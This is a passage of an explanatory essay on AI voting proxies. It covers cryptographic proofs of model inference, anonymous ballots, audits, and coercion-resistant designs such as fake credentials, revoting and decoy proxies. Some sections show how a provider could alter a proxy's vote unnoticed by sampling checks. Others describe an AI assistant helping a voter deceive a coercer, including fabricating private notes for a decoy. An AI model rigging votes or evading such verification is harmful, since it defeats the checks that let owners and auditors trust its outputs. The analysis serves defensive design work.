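| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens, without a GPU | 526 s |
| Solberg, on Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, one GPU | 92.5 s |
| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 1,024 tokens, one GPU | about 9 s (average in batches of 24) |

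With Sable, proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and with FlashProve it takes 70 to 95 times as long, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) costs 6.4 cents. A thousand votes a year would cost Sylvia $64. If a million owners each voted once, the proofs would cost $64,000 and keep about 1,070 GPUs busy for a day. Each proof takes up 134.8 mebibytes, so checking all million would require downloading about 141 terabytes.

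A vote is easy to prove in one respect, because the answer can be a single token, yes or no, and FlashProve checks only one token by default. Fitting in the profile is harder. At roughly four characters per token, FlashProve's 1,024 tokens hold about 4,000 characters for the profile and the bill together. Sable's 4,096 tokens would hold one of the 13,000-character summaries from the Columbia study and a short bill. The full 128,000-character profiles would not fit even in Solberg's longest test, which used 16,384 tokens.

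Neither system is ready for proxies. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they reveal parts of the computation to whoever checks them, and a proxy's computation includes its profile. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge and hide the model's weights, which would suit a profile fine-tuned into the model. A profile in the prompt needs a proof that hides the prompt, which Song's design is meant to provide.

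Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof protects Sylvia only from the people who check it. Whoever produces the proof can see her profile and every step of the computation. If she hired a company with fast GPUs to do this, it could read everything unless the proof was also produced in trusted hardware. She could produce the proof at home, but without a GPU, proving even GPT-2 Large takes nearly nine minutes for 16 tokens.

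The proof also applies to a slightly different model. Ordinary language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the order of the additions, so Sable replaces them with versions that use only whole numbers. On ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. But on multiple-choice questions, which are more like votes, the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals. Sylvia should still rehearse her votes on the version that will cast them.

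Song avoids this replacement, and saves work, by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time without detection. Song chose the settings to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. But a provider that wants to rig a vote doesn't need to save money. If a proxy wrote a thousand tokens of reasoning and the provider changed only the final yes to a no, 105 random checks would miss the change about 90% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes even less computation because it opens only a few paths through the network, but these openings contain values from inside the model and could reveal something about the profile.

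### Casting and counting the ballot

The authority must verify that each ballot comes from a citizen who has not already voted, without learning which citizen. PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, a review of twelve voting protocols for the Ethereum blockchain, describes how Freedom Tool, which people have used in Georgia, Russia and Iran, does this. A voter scans her biometric passport with her phone, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that she is eligible. She registers a new public key for each vote, and later proves that her ballot belongs to one of the registered keys without showing which.

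To stop her from voting twice, the ballot carries a nullifier, a code that her phone computes from a secret number *k*. In the simplest design it is

*N* = *H*(*k*, *x*),

where *H* is a fingerprint function and *x* identifies the question. A second ballot on the visa bill would have the same code, and the authority would reject it. Her ballot on another bill has an unrelated code. Sylvia has to trust the passport office not to invent citizens, and she needs a relay that hides her phone's network address. The cost is modest but noticeable. In Kite, a research design for hidden delegation, PSE found that producing a proof can take minutes on a standard laptop.

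Interfold, a network for private computation, can count the ballots without opening them. Aragon, which makes software for DAOs, offers a test version of Interfold's voting protocol, CRISP. For each vote, CRISP selects by lot a committee of independent operators, who jointly generate a key and each hold only part of it. Voters encrypt their ballots with the public half of this key and attach proofs that the ballots are valid, since otherwise someone could encrypt a 1,000 instead of a 1. A computer adds up the encrypted ballots, and enough committee members then combine their parts of the key to decrypt the total.

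PSE, which reviewed the network when it was called Enclave, describes another feature that makes CRISP ballots hard to sell. Voters can replace their ballots until the deadline, and anyone can add an encrypted zero to any ballot, which leaves the vote unchanged but makes the ciphertext look new. A buyer who sees a ballot change can't tell whether the seller has changed the vote or someone else has added a zero.

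Interfold can prove only that it has added correctly. The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Endorses Interfold, Privacy Protocol for On-Chain Voting and Secret Auctions* explains that proofs for encrypted multiplication still require too much computation. Addition is enough to count a yes/no vote, but announcing only the winner, without the totals, also requires a comparison. Running a language model consists largely of multiplication. Interfold can therefore count the ballots of AI proxies but can't yet run the proxies with the same guarantees.

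The closest project to a sealed voting proxy involves Interfold. *Taiko × The Interfold* announces "agentic proxies" for the DAO of Taiko, another blockchain project. The proxies would act for members without revealing the reasoning behind each action. The announcement gives no technical design, so it is hard to judge how well the proxies would be hidden from the people who run them.

### Why ballots must not be linkable

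A simpler system would give Sylvia a permanent pseudonym and publish all her proxy's ballots under it, but she would not stay anonymous for long. Each yes/no vote that splits people evenly halves the number of people who could be behind a pseudonym. After 33 independent votes there are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possible patterns, more than the world's 8 billion people. Some people would still share a pattern by chance, but after 40 votes any given person's pattern would have about a 99% chance of being unique.

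In practice, identifying someone would take more votes, because real votes are often lopsided and people who agree on one question tend to agree on others. But a proxy might cast thousands. If Sylvia had told colleagues how she voted on a few dozen of them, any colleague could find her pseudonym and read the rest. Even someone who could guess her votes with only 75% accuracy would have 0.19 bits of identifying information per vote, so about 175 votes would be enough to single her out from the whole world.

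Linked ballots would also serve as receipts. A coercer could order Sylvia to vote for the visa bill and give her a random list of answers to 33 questions about park benches. If one pseudonym showed exactly those answers and a yes on the bill, he would know she had obeyed. Among a million owners, the chance that somebody else produced the same pattern is about one in 8,600.

The nullifier therefore has to change with every question, and nothing else on a ballot may identify its owner. Her commitment can't appear with the ballot, so the proof shows only that the commitment is somewhere on the list. The proxy also has to send its ballots separately and at random times, because anyone who saw a thousand ballots arrive together could tell that they had the same owner.

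### Audits that read no individual proxy

A proof that Sylvia's ballot followed from her profile doesn't show that she would agree with the ballot. Her profile might include dubious sources she once read out of curiosity, and her proxy could then cast a vote she would reject, even though the proof is valid. Somebody has to check whether proxies vote as their owners would want, preferably without looking inside anyone's proxy.

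Auditors can test the shared model on invented profiles. They could write 3,000 profiles of citizens who clearly oppose a tax, vary their ages, jobs and ways of speaking, and check whether the model votes against the tax for all of them. If it never fails, they can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than one in a thousand profiles of that kind. Such a test would reveal a general slant, like the Columbia twins' bias toward regulation, and anyone can repeat it because it uses no personal data. But real profiles are messier than invented ones, and a model could vote correctly except when a profile contains a rare phrase that the auditors never tried.

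Checks inside the sealed environment can use real profiles. A program in the trusted hardware could rerun each proxy on a paraphrase of the bill and count the votes that change, which would show whether the wording had decided the result. It could also choose a thousand owners at random, ask them for their own answers and compare these with their proxies' votes. If 90% matched, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The provider must not be able to predict which owners will be chosen, or it could treat them better than the rest.

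Some of the mismatches would come from the owners' own inconsistency, since people contradict themselves within two weeks on about a fifth of survey questions. The check could also miss a small group whose proxies were nearly always wrong. If the group made up 1% of owners, the sample would include only about ten of its members.

Auditors can't safely publish even exact totals. Suppose 57 proxies in Sylvia's town voted wrongly before she joined and 58 did afterwards, with nothing else changed. Everyone would know that hers voted wrongly, and anyone who also knew how it voted could work out her real opinion. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the totals. With the standard method, the noise in a count is typically about 1/ε, and adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most *e*^ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise is about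 10 and the factor about 1.11. An error of 10 hardly matters among 100,000 owners, but it would make the figure for a village of 50 useless.

Repeated audits weaken the protection because, in the simplest accounting, their values of ε add up. To keep the total at 1 over a thousand questions, each audit could use only 0.001, and its noise would be about 1,000. That is 0.1% of a million owners but 10% of a town of 10,000. More refined accounting allows less noise, but audits of small places would still be inaccurate.

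Sylvia can't use any of these audits to check whether her own proxy is right. PSE describes the same problem with human delegates in DAOs, who can promise one thing to the people who chose them and vote for another if their votes are secret. PSE suggests keeping voters' choice of delegate private and making the delegates vote openly, as members of parliament do. A member of parliament's vote reveals little about any single constituent, but an AI proxy has only one owner, so making its vote public would make hers public too.

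### Committees and program obfuscation

An Interfold committee can decrypt individual ballots as well as the total if enough of its members collude. Operators deposit money, which they lose if they misbehave, but this deters only misbehaviour that somebody can detect. Members who secretly combined their keys would leave no trace on the ledger.

Thousands of votes also give corrupt operators many chances. Suppose that a tenth of the network's operators are corrupt, and that any five members of a nine-member committee can decrypt. A randomly chosen committee has only about a 0.09% chance of having a corrupt majority. But if the network draws a new committee for each of a thousand votes, the chance that at least one has a corrupt majority is 59%. Larger committees would reduce this risk but cost more. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) also argues that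 a committee's workload grows with demand. Fewer operators can then afford the hardware, which makes collusion easier.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Buterin hope to replace committees with program obfuscation. An obfuscated program gives the same outputs as the original, but nobody can see how it works. A program with the decryption key hidden inside could release the vote total and nothing else. In Suegami and Bottazzi's design, several parties would prepare the program together, and it would be secure if at least one of them was honest.

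In a June 2026 essay, Buterin called the running times of current schemes "literally galactic". Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that, with cautious settings, they would exceed the lifetime of the universe. Suegami and Bottazzi think the missing pieces are now concrete engineering problems, but no voting system can rely on these schemes yet.

Obfuscation would also be a risky way to hide a proxy. An obfuscated copy of Sylvia's proxy would conceal her profile, but anyone who had the copy could run it on every bill and read its votes, so its output would have to be encrypted as well.

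### Ballots that outlast their encryption

A blockchain keeps encrypted ballots permanently, so secrecy has to last as long as anyone might punish the voter. Sylvia might vote at twenty and still have reason to fear a new government at seventy, and few people would trust an encryption method to stay secure for fifty years.

Quantum computers are the best-known threat. A large enough one could break the public-key encryption that most systems have relied on for decades. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published replacements designed to resist such machines. Switching to them does not protect ballots encrypted with the older methods, because anyone can copy those ballots now and decrypt them once the hardware exists.

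PSE rates Interfold's protocol as vulnerable to quantum computers because it relies partly on older cryptography, such as the proof system Groth16. For ballots already on the ledger, the encryption matters more, because anyone who broke it could read them. Someone who broke Groth16 in 2040 could forge new proofs, but the votes of 2026 would be over, and a properly generated Groth16 proof reveals no secrets even to someone with unlimited computing power.

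Everlasting privacy means the published record will never reveal how anyone voted, however powerful computers become. One way to achieve it is to publish readable votes that nobody can connect with a voter. Buterin says zero-knowledge proofs of eligibility can make a voter's anonymity unconditional. A future code-breaker would then learn that somebody voted yes, but not who.

Another way is to publish a commitment that fits both votes. In a common version, Sylvia's phone computes

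*C* = *gᵛhʳ*,

where *g* and *h* are public numbers in a suitable system of arithmetic, *v* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *r* is a new random number. It publishes *C* and sends *v* and *r* privately to the counting servers. For every *C*, one value of *r* fits a yes and another fits a no, so even a computer that found both could not tell which one she had used. Someone who could find both values during the vote might be able to change a yes into a no, but finding them in 2040 would be too late to affect the result. The result needs protection only until the count is over, and secrecy needs it for decades, so this is a sensible exchange.

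Everlasting privacy covers only what the system publishes. An eavesdropper could record *v* and *r* on their way to the servers and decrypt them years later. He would learn more by recording Sylvia's profile on its way to the data centre, because he could run the proxy on questions that had never come to a vote.

### What an owner can still show

All these methods hide Sylvia's proxy from people she doesn't want to see it. They can't stop her from showing it to someone who pays or threatens her, and they make what she shows more convincing. A vote buyer can ask her for the file and its random number, compute the commitment himself and find it on the authority's list. He can then use the proof attached to her ballot to confirm that the vote followed from that file. If she also gives him the secret number *k*, he can compute her nullifier and check that the ballot arrived.

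PSE found a similar weakness in Kite, where a coercer can demand the random numbers a voter used to encrypt her choice. A chip in Sylvia's phone could hide those numbers even from her, but her husband could still stand beside her while she told the proxy what she wanted.

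## Letting a coerced owner vote freely

A husband who watches his wife instruct her proxy controls her vote, unless she can secretly cast another. Over about twenty years, designers of online elections have come up with credentials that look valid but produce votes that aren't counted, ballots that a voter can secretly replace, and voting keys that she can secretly change.

### Fake credentials

In 2005 the cryptographers Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed letting voters have fake credentials as well as a real one. The voter receives her real credential at registration, out of the coercer's sight, and the authority keeps an encrypted copy. If someone later makes her vote in front of him, she uses a fake, and if he demands her credential, she gives him a fake. The system accepts any ballot cast with the fake as it would any other. After voting closes, several servers shuffle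 the ballots and the encrypted copies so that nobody can connect them with voters. The servers then compare the two sets and discard every ballot whose credential has no match.

In this scheme the voter has to trust the registrar, who could hand her nothing but fakes and use the real credential himself. She needs to know that hers is real without being able to prove it to anyone else. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a solution that uses a privacy booth, a kiosk with a printer, and a pile of envelopes with random codes on them. To make her real credential, the voter follows four steps:

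1. She scans a ticket from the check-in desk.
2. The kiosk prints a symbol and a code, which commits it to the first part of a mathematical proof.
3. She picks any envelope with the same symbol and scans its random code. This works as a question that the kiosk could not have foreseen.
4. The kiosk prints the answer, which completes the proof that the credential is real.

To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first and the kiosk prints everything at once. Because the kiosk has the question before it prints the proof, it can make up a proof of something false. The real and fake papers look alike and pass the same checks. Only the order of the steps differs, and only the voter saw that. Finogina and Herranz's design with the memorised code relies on the same trick. The voter marks the envelopes with a pen to tell them apart, and later activates the real credential on a device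 she trusts, which may be a friend's.

This works only if the registrar is not helping the coercer and the voter does not film herself in the booth. She also has to hide the real credential afterwards and lie convincingly. The coercer must not learn how many credentials she made, or he could demand them all and vote the same way with each, so even the printer's noise must not reveal the number. She must also have made a fake before she needed one. To encourage this, the kiosk labels fakes "test credentials" and lists other uses for them, such as showing friends how the system works.

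### A test in a Boston park

*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of TRIP with 150 people recruited in a suburban park in Boston. A control group of 30 received only a real credential. The other 120 learned about fake credentials, and 92 chose to make at least one. For half of the 120, the researchers rigged the kiosk to issue a fake credential in place of the real one. Everyone then cast a mock vote on a non-political question.

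| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Understood what fake credentials are for | 96% of 120 |
| Would make them in a real election | 53% of 120 |
| Made fakes, then failed to vote with the real credential | 9 of 92 |
| Registered, activated and voted correctly without help | 83% of 150 |
| Reported the rigged kiosk to staff, without a prior warning | 3 of 30 |
| Reported the rigged kiosk to staff, after a video that warned of it | 14 of 30 |

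One of the nine people who failed to vote with their real credential had thrown it away by mistake. The other eight had marked their envelopes clearly, and the researchers could not find out what went wrong. Some may have treated the researcher as a coercer. All of them voted within minutes of registering, so the study can't show whether people would still know which credential was real a year later.

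Twenty-six percent of the participants said that they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote buying, most often by a family member (15%). This suggests that designers should worry about coercers who live with the voter. The figures don't measure how common coercion and vote buying are, since several people may know of the same incident.

The kiosk results are more encouraging than they look. If each cheated voter has a 10% chance of reporting a rigged kiosk, the chance that 50 voters are cheated without a single report is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). The reports would help only if officials took them seriously.

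For a proxy, the nine mistakes are the bigger worry. A voter who mixes up her credentials loses one vote, but an owner who attaches the real credential to the wrong proxy could cast a thousand votes a year for her coercer's side. The system can't warn her, because a coercer looking over her shoulder would see the warning too.

### Revoting

Estonia has offered online voting since 2005, and the share of voters who use it has grown from 2% to over half. People can vote online repeatedly, and only the last vote counts. A paper ballot cast in person overrides any online vote, and people can cast one after online voting closes. A wife can therefore vote as her husband wants while he watches, then vote again from work.

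A coercer can stop the owner from replacing her vote by making her vote just before the deadline, or by keeping her identity card until then. A paper ballot helps only if she can get to a polling station without him noticing. Merino and colleagues also point out that the authority can't publish which online votes it replaced with paper ones without letting coercers read the list, so the public has to trust the authority not to count both.

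Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso (2020), in *VOTEAGAIN*, designed a revoting system in which the public can check more of the count:

1. Each time the voter wants to vote, she identifies herself to a polling authority. It gives her a one-time token containing her voter number and a ballot counter, both encrypted.
2. She encrypts her vote and posts it with the token on a public list.
3. After the deadline, a server shuffles the ballots, decrypts the voter numbers and counters, and keeps the last ballot for each number.
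4. A group of trustees decrypts only the votes on those last ballots.

The voter numbers are random and don't identify anyone, but the size of a group of ballots can identify a voter. A coercer could order a voter to vote exactly 1,009 times and then look for a group of 1,009 ballots. If he finds a group of 1,010 instead, she has voted again.

The server adds dummy ballots to hide how many each voter cast. Suppose two voters have cast four ballots between them. If each cast two, the server adds one dummy voter with one ballot and another with three. If one cast three and the other cast one, it adds two dummy voters with two ballots each. Both cases produce groups of one, two, two and three ballots. The encrypted zeros in Interfold's voting protocol serve a similar purpose.

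Dummies also speed up the count. For an election the size of the Iowa Democratic caucus, with 176,574 voters, Lueks and colleagues put the computing time at under 14 minutes on one processor core, compared with 1.8 years for an earlier revoting scheme. But voters have to trust both the polling authority and the server not to help a coercer. They also need some time alone between the coercion and the deadline, and a means of identification that nobody can take away or copy.

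An owner with a thousand votes a year would hardly have time to replace them by hand. A second program, on a computer her husband doesn't know about, could replace them shortly before each deadline. But if he also sets the proxy on her phone to vote at the last second, whichever ballot arrives later counts.

### Secret key changes

MACI, short for Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, is software for voting on a blockchain. It lets voters cancel their keys without anyone noticing. The original proposal, *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, works as follows:

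1. Each voter registers a public key and keeps the matching private key, with which she signs her messages.
2. During the vote, she posts encrypted messages that only an operator can read. A message contains either a vote or a new key.
3. After the deadline, the operator reads the messages in order and ignores any that the voter signed with a key she had already replaced.
4. The operator publishes the result and a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these rules.

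Suppose Sylvia secretly changes her key on Monday. On Tuesday she signs a yes vote with the old key, shows a vote buyer the message and proves what it contains. The operator will ignore that vote, and she votes no with the new key. The buyer can't rule out that she changed her key, so he has no reason to pay.

The coercer might ask Sylvia for her key. The two of them could then race to change it, and according to the proposal, he would have a 50% chance of winning. The proposal also lets anyone with a voter's key take her deposit, which should make her reluctant to hand the key over. One reader found a gap at the start of the voting period, when the first voter to post a message can show that she had not already changed her key. The reply was that software could change everyone's key automatically as soon as voting opens.

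*Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure* (MACI) describes a system in which voters must trust a coordinator who can decrypt every vote. The coordinator can't falsify the result, but could tell a coercer which voters had obeyed.

Trusted hardware is another problem that the proposal does not fully solve. A vote seller could keep her key from the beginning in a chip that changes it only to keys the buyer knows. This matters for proxies because the same kind of chip is the most practical way to hide an owner's profile from the provider. If Sylvia's proxy already ran in one, a buyer would only need to get her to load a different program.

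MACI was meant to counter bribery that happens entirely online, not coercion by someone in the same room, such as a husband. Its developers archived the code on 19 August 2026, according to *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting*, so anyone who adopts it now will probably have to maintain it themselves.

| | Fake credentials (TRIP) | Revoting (VoteAgain) | Key changes (MACI) |
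|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure, the voter | Uses a fake credential | Obeys, then votes again | Uses a key she has replaced |
| She needs privacy | At registration and once during the vote | Between the pressure and the deadline | Before the pressure and once to vote |
| She has to trust | The registrar | The polling authority and the tally server | The operator |

### When the authorities are the coercers

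None of these defences helps a voter whose government runs the registration office and holds all the decryption keys. Cryptographers have proposed anamorphic voting for this situation. The voter casts an ordinary-looking ballot that also contains a hidden message for an outside observer.

A simple version needs only a secret key that Sylvia and the observer agreed on in advance. Suppose the government orders her to vote yes and she wants to vote no. Encryption uses a random number, so a yes vote can produce many different ciphertexts. Her phone encrypts the yes, uses the secret key to compute a fingerprint of the ciphertext, and checks the fingerprint's last binary digit. If the digit is 1, the phone encrypts the yes again with a new random number. When the digit is 0, which stands for no, the phone sends the ballot. This takes two attempts on average.

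The government decrypts the ballot and finds a yes vote. It can even demand the random number, which looks like any other random number. The observer computes the same fingerprint and reads the no vote from it.

The official count still includes Sylvia's vote as a yes, so she has told the observer the truth but hasn't voted freely. If enough people did the same, the observer could publish a second tally as evidence that the official one was coerced, though the public would have to believe the observer. A proxy could send such messages on every vote, but only from a device the government can't read. If the proxy's provider chose the random numbers, the provider could find the secret key too.

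### A decoy proxy

Fake credentials carry over to proxies most naturally. Sylvia can attach a fake one to a decoy proxy, which seems to vote but whose ballots the authority discards. TRIP's designers had human voters in mind, so the steps below are an extension of their scheme:

1. In a privacy booth, Sylvia makes a real credential and a fake one.
2. She attaches the real credential to her real profile, on a device her husband can't open.
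3. She makes a copy of the profile, a twin, and changes its politics so that it opposes the visas for refugees from Mars. Her friends, her taste in music and her views on park benches stay the same.
4. She attaches the fake credential to the twin and keeps it on her phone.
5. Both proxies vote on every question, and the authority drops the twin's ballots during the count.

When a woman's husband demands to see her proxy, she shows him its twin instead. He can read the twin's memory, rehearse with it the vote on tomorrow's bill and give it new instructions without affecting the result.

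To fool him, the twin has to look like a proxy whose votes count. If the authority's public list of commitments contained only real profiles, he could compute the twin's commitment and find it missing. The list must therefore include twins, and the authority must separate them from the real profiles only after shuffling. The twin also needs a believable voting log. Voting with a fake credential in TRIP creates a fake voting history, which would provide one, but only from the day Sylvia created the twin, so a twin she made last week would have no votes from last year.

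She also needs to reach the real proxy without anyone watching, and nothing else may reveal that it exists. An invoice for two proxies, a confirmation email or an automatic backup would reveal it. An audit could also show which proxy counts if auditors ask randomly chosen owners to compare their own answers with their proxies' votes, but choose only among real proxies. To prevent this, they would have to invite the owners of twins too and discard those answers.

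Finally, Sylvia must know which proxy is real and be unable to prove it. She can tell from the order in which the kiosk printed her credentials, but she has to remember which one is real for years, which nobody in the Boston study had to do.

### How a coercer could find the real proxy

How convincing the twin must be depends on what Sylvia's husband wants. If he orders her to make her proxy oppose the visas, she can make the twin by copying her real profile and adding his instruction. Her proxy would look exactly the same if she had obeyed, so he learns nothing by testing the twin. If he wants to know what she really thinks, the twin has to look like a sincere record of the views of someone he has lived with for years.

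Suppose the coercer knows the owner's answers to a range of questions. Her real proxy would match 90% of them, and the twin would match only 80% because of its altered politics. If he starts out thinking each is equally likely, 20 questions will let him tell the two apart about 73% of the time. With 200 questions, that rises to about 98%. Under Küsters and colleagues' definition of coercion resistance, δ rises from about 0.47 to 0.96. Unlike a paper ballot, a proxy can answer 200 questions in minutes.

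The coercer also has more time to catch Sylvia than he would in an election, after which he would have to start again at the next one. A proxy votes all year, so she has to keep up the deception throughout. Suppose he has a 1% chance of catching her each time she opens the real proxy. If she checks it weekly for five years, he has a 93% chance of catching her at least once. If she checks it once a year, his chance is only 5%, but she may discover a mistake hundreds of votes too late.

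If both proxies are on one phone and he controls it, he can instruct both to vote his way without knowing which is real. Sylvia could keep the real one on a friend's device, but that would expose her politics to the friend. More decoys would not help if he could find them all.

Vote totals can also reveal that Sylvia is disobeying her husband, even if he never finds the other proxy. Suppose 101 people vote on her village's affairs, and each of the other 100 is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. On every question, her husband picks yes or no at random, orders her to vote that way, and counts how many villagers did. If she ignores him, she will still match his orders half the time by chance. After one vote, he can judge whether she is obeying with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. After 400 votes he will be right 84% of the time, and after 1,600 about 98%.

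He would need fewer votes if he could predict what the neighbours would do. In an electorate of a million, the same test would take about 16 million votes, so national questions are safe from it. For small electorates, the authority could publish only the winner, or combine several villages before publishing totals.

### An AI that helps the voter lie

Language models could help the owner as well as the coercer. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (March 2026) includes an idea for an "AI Coercion Assistant". In the paper's voting scheme, a machine at the polling station draws a random number for each voter and prints a receipt with a number beside every candidate. The voter's own number is beside her choice, and the others belong to people who voted earlier. After the election, she can check on a public list that her number appears with the right candidate.

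A coercer might tell a voter to vote for A if her number is even and for B if it is odd. If she wants to vote for C, she types his instruction into the machine, and the assistant finds an earlier voter's even number to print beside A. She can then tell the coercer that this number was hers. If she tells the assistant that her husband voted on the same machine two hours ago, it will avoid numbers from that time, in case he recognises his own on her receipt.

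The paper presents this as a hypothetical addition to machines that already have an AI assistant. It does not necessarily recommend the addition, because extra features can allow new attacks. Nobody has tested whether frightened voters would use it well.

Sylvia's assistant could also improve her decoy proxy by asking both proxies the questions her husband is likely to ask, then correcting any suspicious differences before he asks them. She has an advantage because her assistant can compare the decoy with the original, while her husband sees only the decoy.

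But if an assistant rewrote years of Sylvia's emails to suit the twin's politics, he could compare them with the ones she sent him, and other recipients may have copies too. It would be safer to leave the emails unchanged and invent private notes, or conversations in which she explained her views to the proxy. His own model could still look for inconsistencies between the notes and the emails. The assistant would also have a record of Sylvia asking for a decoy, which she would have to hide as carefully as the real proxy.

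### How often an owner needs to be alone

Each of these defences requires the voter to be out of the coercer's reach at some point. TRIP uses a booth for this, and VoteAgain relies on a free moment before the deadline. A MACI voter has to change her key unobserved, and the anamorphic voter has to agree on a secret with the observer. Better cryptography can shorten this moment or move it to a more convenient time, but a voter whom the coercer watches constantly looks just like one who obeys him.

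With paper ballots, the state gives each voter a moment of privacy at every election. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) proposes that members of online communities meet in person every week, month, quarter or year, and that each receive one anonymous voting token that expires at the next meeting. Ford, who later worked on TRIP, suggests adding a similar moment of enforced privacy to protect participants from coercion and vote buying.

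How often a proxy's owner would need one depends partly on how many votes she can afford to lose. Suppose the coercion begins without warning, at a random time, before she has made a decoy. On average she has to wait half the interval between visits before she can get new credentials. At a thousand votes a year, the coercer controls the following number in the meantime:

| Visits to the booth | Average wait | Votes lost |
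|---|---:|---:|
| Every five years | 2.5 years | 2,500 |
| Every year | 6 months | 500 |
| Every month | 15 days | 42 |
| Every week | 3.5 days | 10 |

A coercer could forbid a voter to go to the registration office. Merino and colleagues therefore suggest that credentials expire, so that he has to let her renew them or lose the online vote he controls. The authority could also choose some voters by lottery for early renewal. If a victim or her friend secretly asked for help, officials could then summon her and let the coercer think the lottery had picked her.

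The booth could also save Sylvia from having to hide her real proxy at home. If a coercer may search voters as soon as they leave, TRIP lets them delegate their vote to a political party while still in the booth and go home with only fake credentials. Sylvia could likewise leave her real proxy with the authority or a provider and open it only from the booth. There she could read its log and correct the proxy where it had made mistakes, and her husband would find only decoys at home. But she would have to trust whoever kept the real proxy. If she visited once a year and the proxy was right 90% of the time, she would also find about a hundred wrong votes at each visit, all too late to change.

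Monthly visits would catch mistakes sooner. At half an hour each, they would take six hours a year, not counting travel. Merino and colleagues cite an estimate that a voter needs 19 to 44 seconds to mark a ballot with a single choice. At that rate, Sylvia could mark at least 490 ballots herself in six hours, if she spent no time reading the bills.

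## Whether a proxy's votes should be secret at all

If everyone voted in public, Sylvia would not need a decoy proxy or a monthly trip to a booth. Her proxy could publish each vote with its reasons, and anyone who suspected the provider of tampering could ask owners whether the published votes were what they wanted. A few philosophers have argued that citizens ought to vote openly, but they had human voters in mind, and some of their arguments are weaker when a proxy casts the vote.

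### The case for open voting

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill accepted that secrecy is sometimes justified, even imperative, but thought this was rarely so in politics. He reasoned that a vote gives the voter power over other people, so voting is a duty to the public, and the public may watch how each voter performs it. He compared the voter to a juror, who must give an honest verdict regardless of personal preference. But jurors reach their verdicts in private, which weakens the comparison.

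Mill thought that coercion by landlords and employers had been the main danger thirty years earlier, but that by his own time voters did more harm through selfishness and spite. He argued that a man who has to defend an unpopular vote to his neighbours will make sure he has good grounds for it.

Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), reach a similar conclusion by assuming that people care mostly about money and what others think of them. If a voter would be $12,000 better off under one candidate and has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, voting for that candidate is worth one dollar to him. Almost anything can outweigh that, including a grudge, a famous supporter or the order of names on the ballot paper.

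If a voter's friends and colleagues might see how he voted, he would also think about keeping their respect. Brennan and Pettit argue that in a society with many different groups, he can best do this by voting in a way he could defend to anyone, which requires reasons that concern the common good and not just his own income. They make a modest proposal in which several voters would enter the polling station together, and those who favoured A would walk to one booth and those who favoured B to another. Nobody would write down who went where, but voters could not opt out.

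Brennan and Pettit cite American research by Kinder and Kiewiet, which found that voters judge governments by the national economy more than by their own finances. They find this encouraging, but those voters had voted in secret, so there may be less selfishness for open voting to correct than Mill supposed.

Engelen and Nys, in *Against the Secret Ballot* (2013), call secrecy "second-best at best" but worry that shame, which may make people vote more responsibly, may also cause new problems. Vandamme (2017), in *Voting Secrecy and the Right to Justification*, describes their solution, a "Justification Day". Everyone would vote in secret, knowing that organisers would later pick about 1% of citizens at random (about 450,000 people in France), reveal their votes to small groups of strangers and ask those citizens to explain their choices.

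Vandamme doubts that this would work. If attendance were voluntary, few people would come. Only 3% of people randomly invited to a Belgian citizens' assembly in 2011 accepted, and 30% of those dropped out at the last minute. If attendance were compulsory, some people might stop voting to avoid it. The burden would be far heavier with proxies, since an owner with a thousand votes a year and a 1% chance of being called to explain each one would have to explain about ten a year.

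### Who would be watching

Manin points out in *Open Voting in General Elections* that nobody would read the voting records of millions of strangers, so the whole public would not watch each voter in the way Mill imagined. People would look up their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and there is no reason to think these observers are less selfish or better informed than the voter. Candidates would look up everybody, because they have the most to gain. They could then offer a voter a personal reward or threaten her with something like a tax audit, and check whether she had complied. Rich people would gain influence too, because they have more to offer.

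Manin has in mind a public record of every vote, which Brennan and Pettit explicitly reject. But their two booths would no longer prevent such a record, because anyone could now film the queue, whereas in 1990 a party would have needed a clerk who was good at remembering faces.

Many DAOs use open voting, in which anyone can see how each account voted. Vitalik Buterin, who was not impressed with the results, wrote in January 2026 that "without privacy, governance becomes a social game," according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). He considers the social pressure that Brennan and Pettit want voters to feel one of the main problems with DAOs.

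In *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, Lever (2007) objects to open voting even where nobody bribes or threatens anyone. She argues that the reasons for watching representatives don't carry over to voters, because representatives govern other people who have trusted them with power, while citizens all have the same small share of it. She also thinks that public scrutiny would favour "the presumptuous, thick-skinned, confident and socially advantaged", and that it is insulting to assume people will vote responsibly only if someone is watching. Vandamme shares her concern about the shy and the poor, but replies that the secret ballot rests on an equally insulting assumption that people would abuse open voting.

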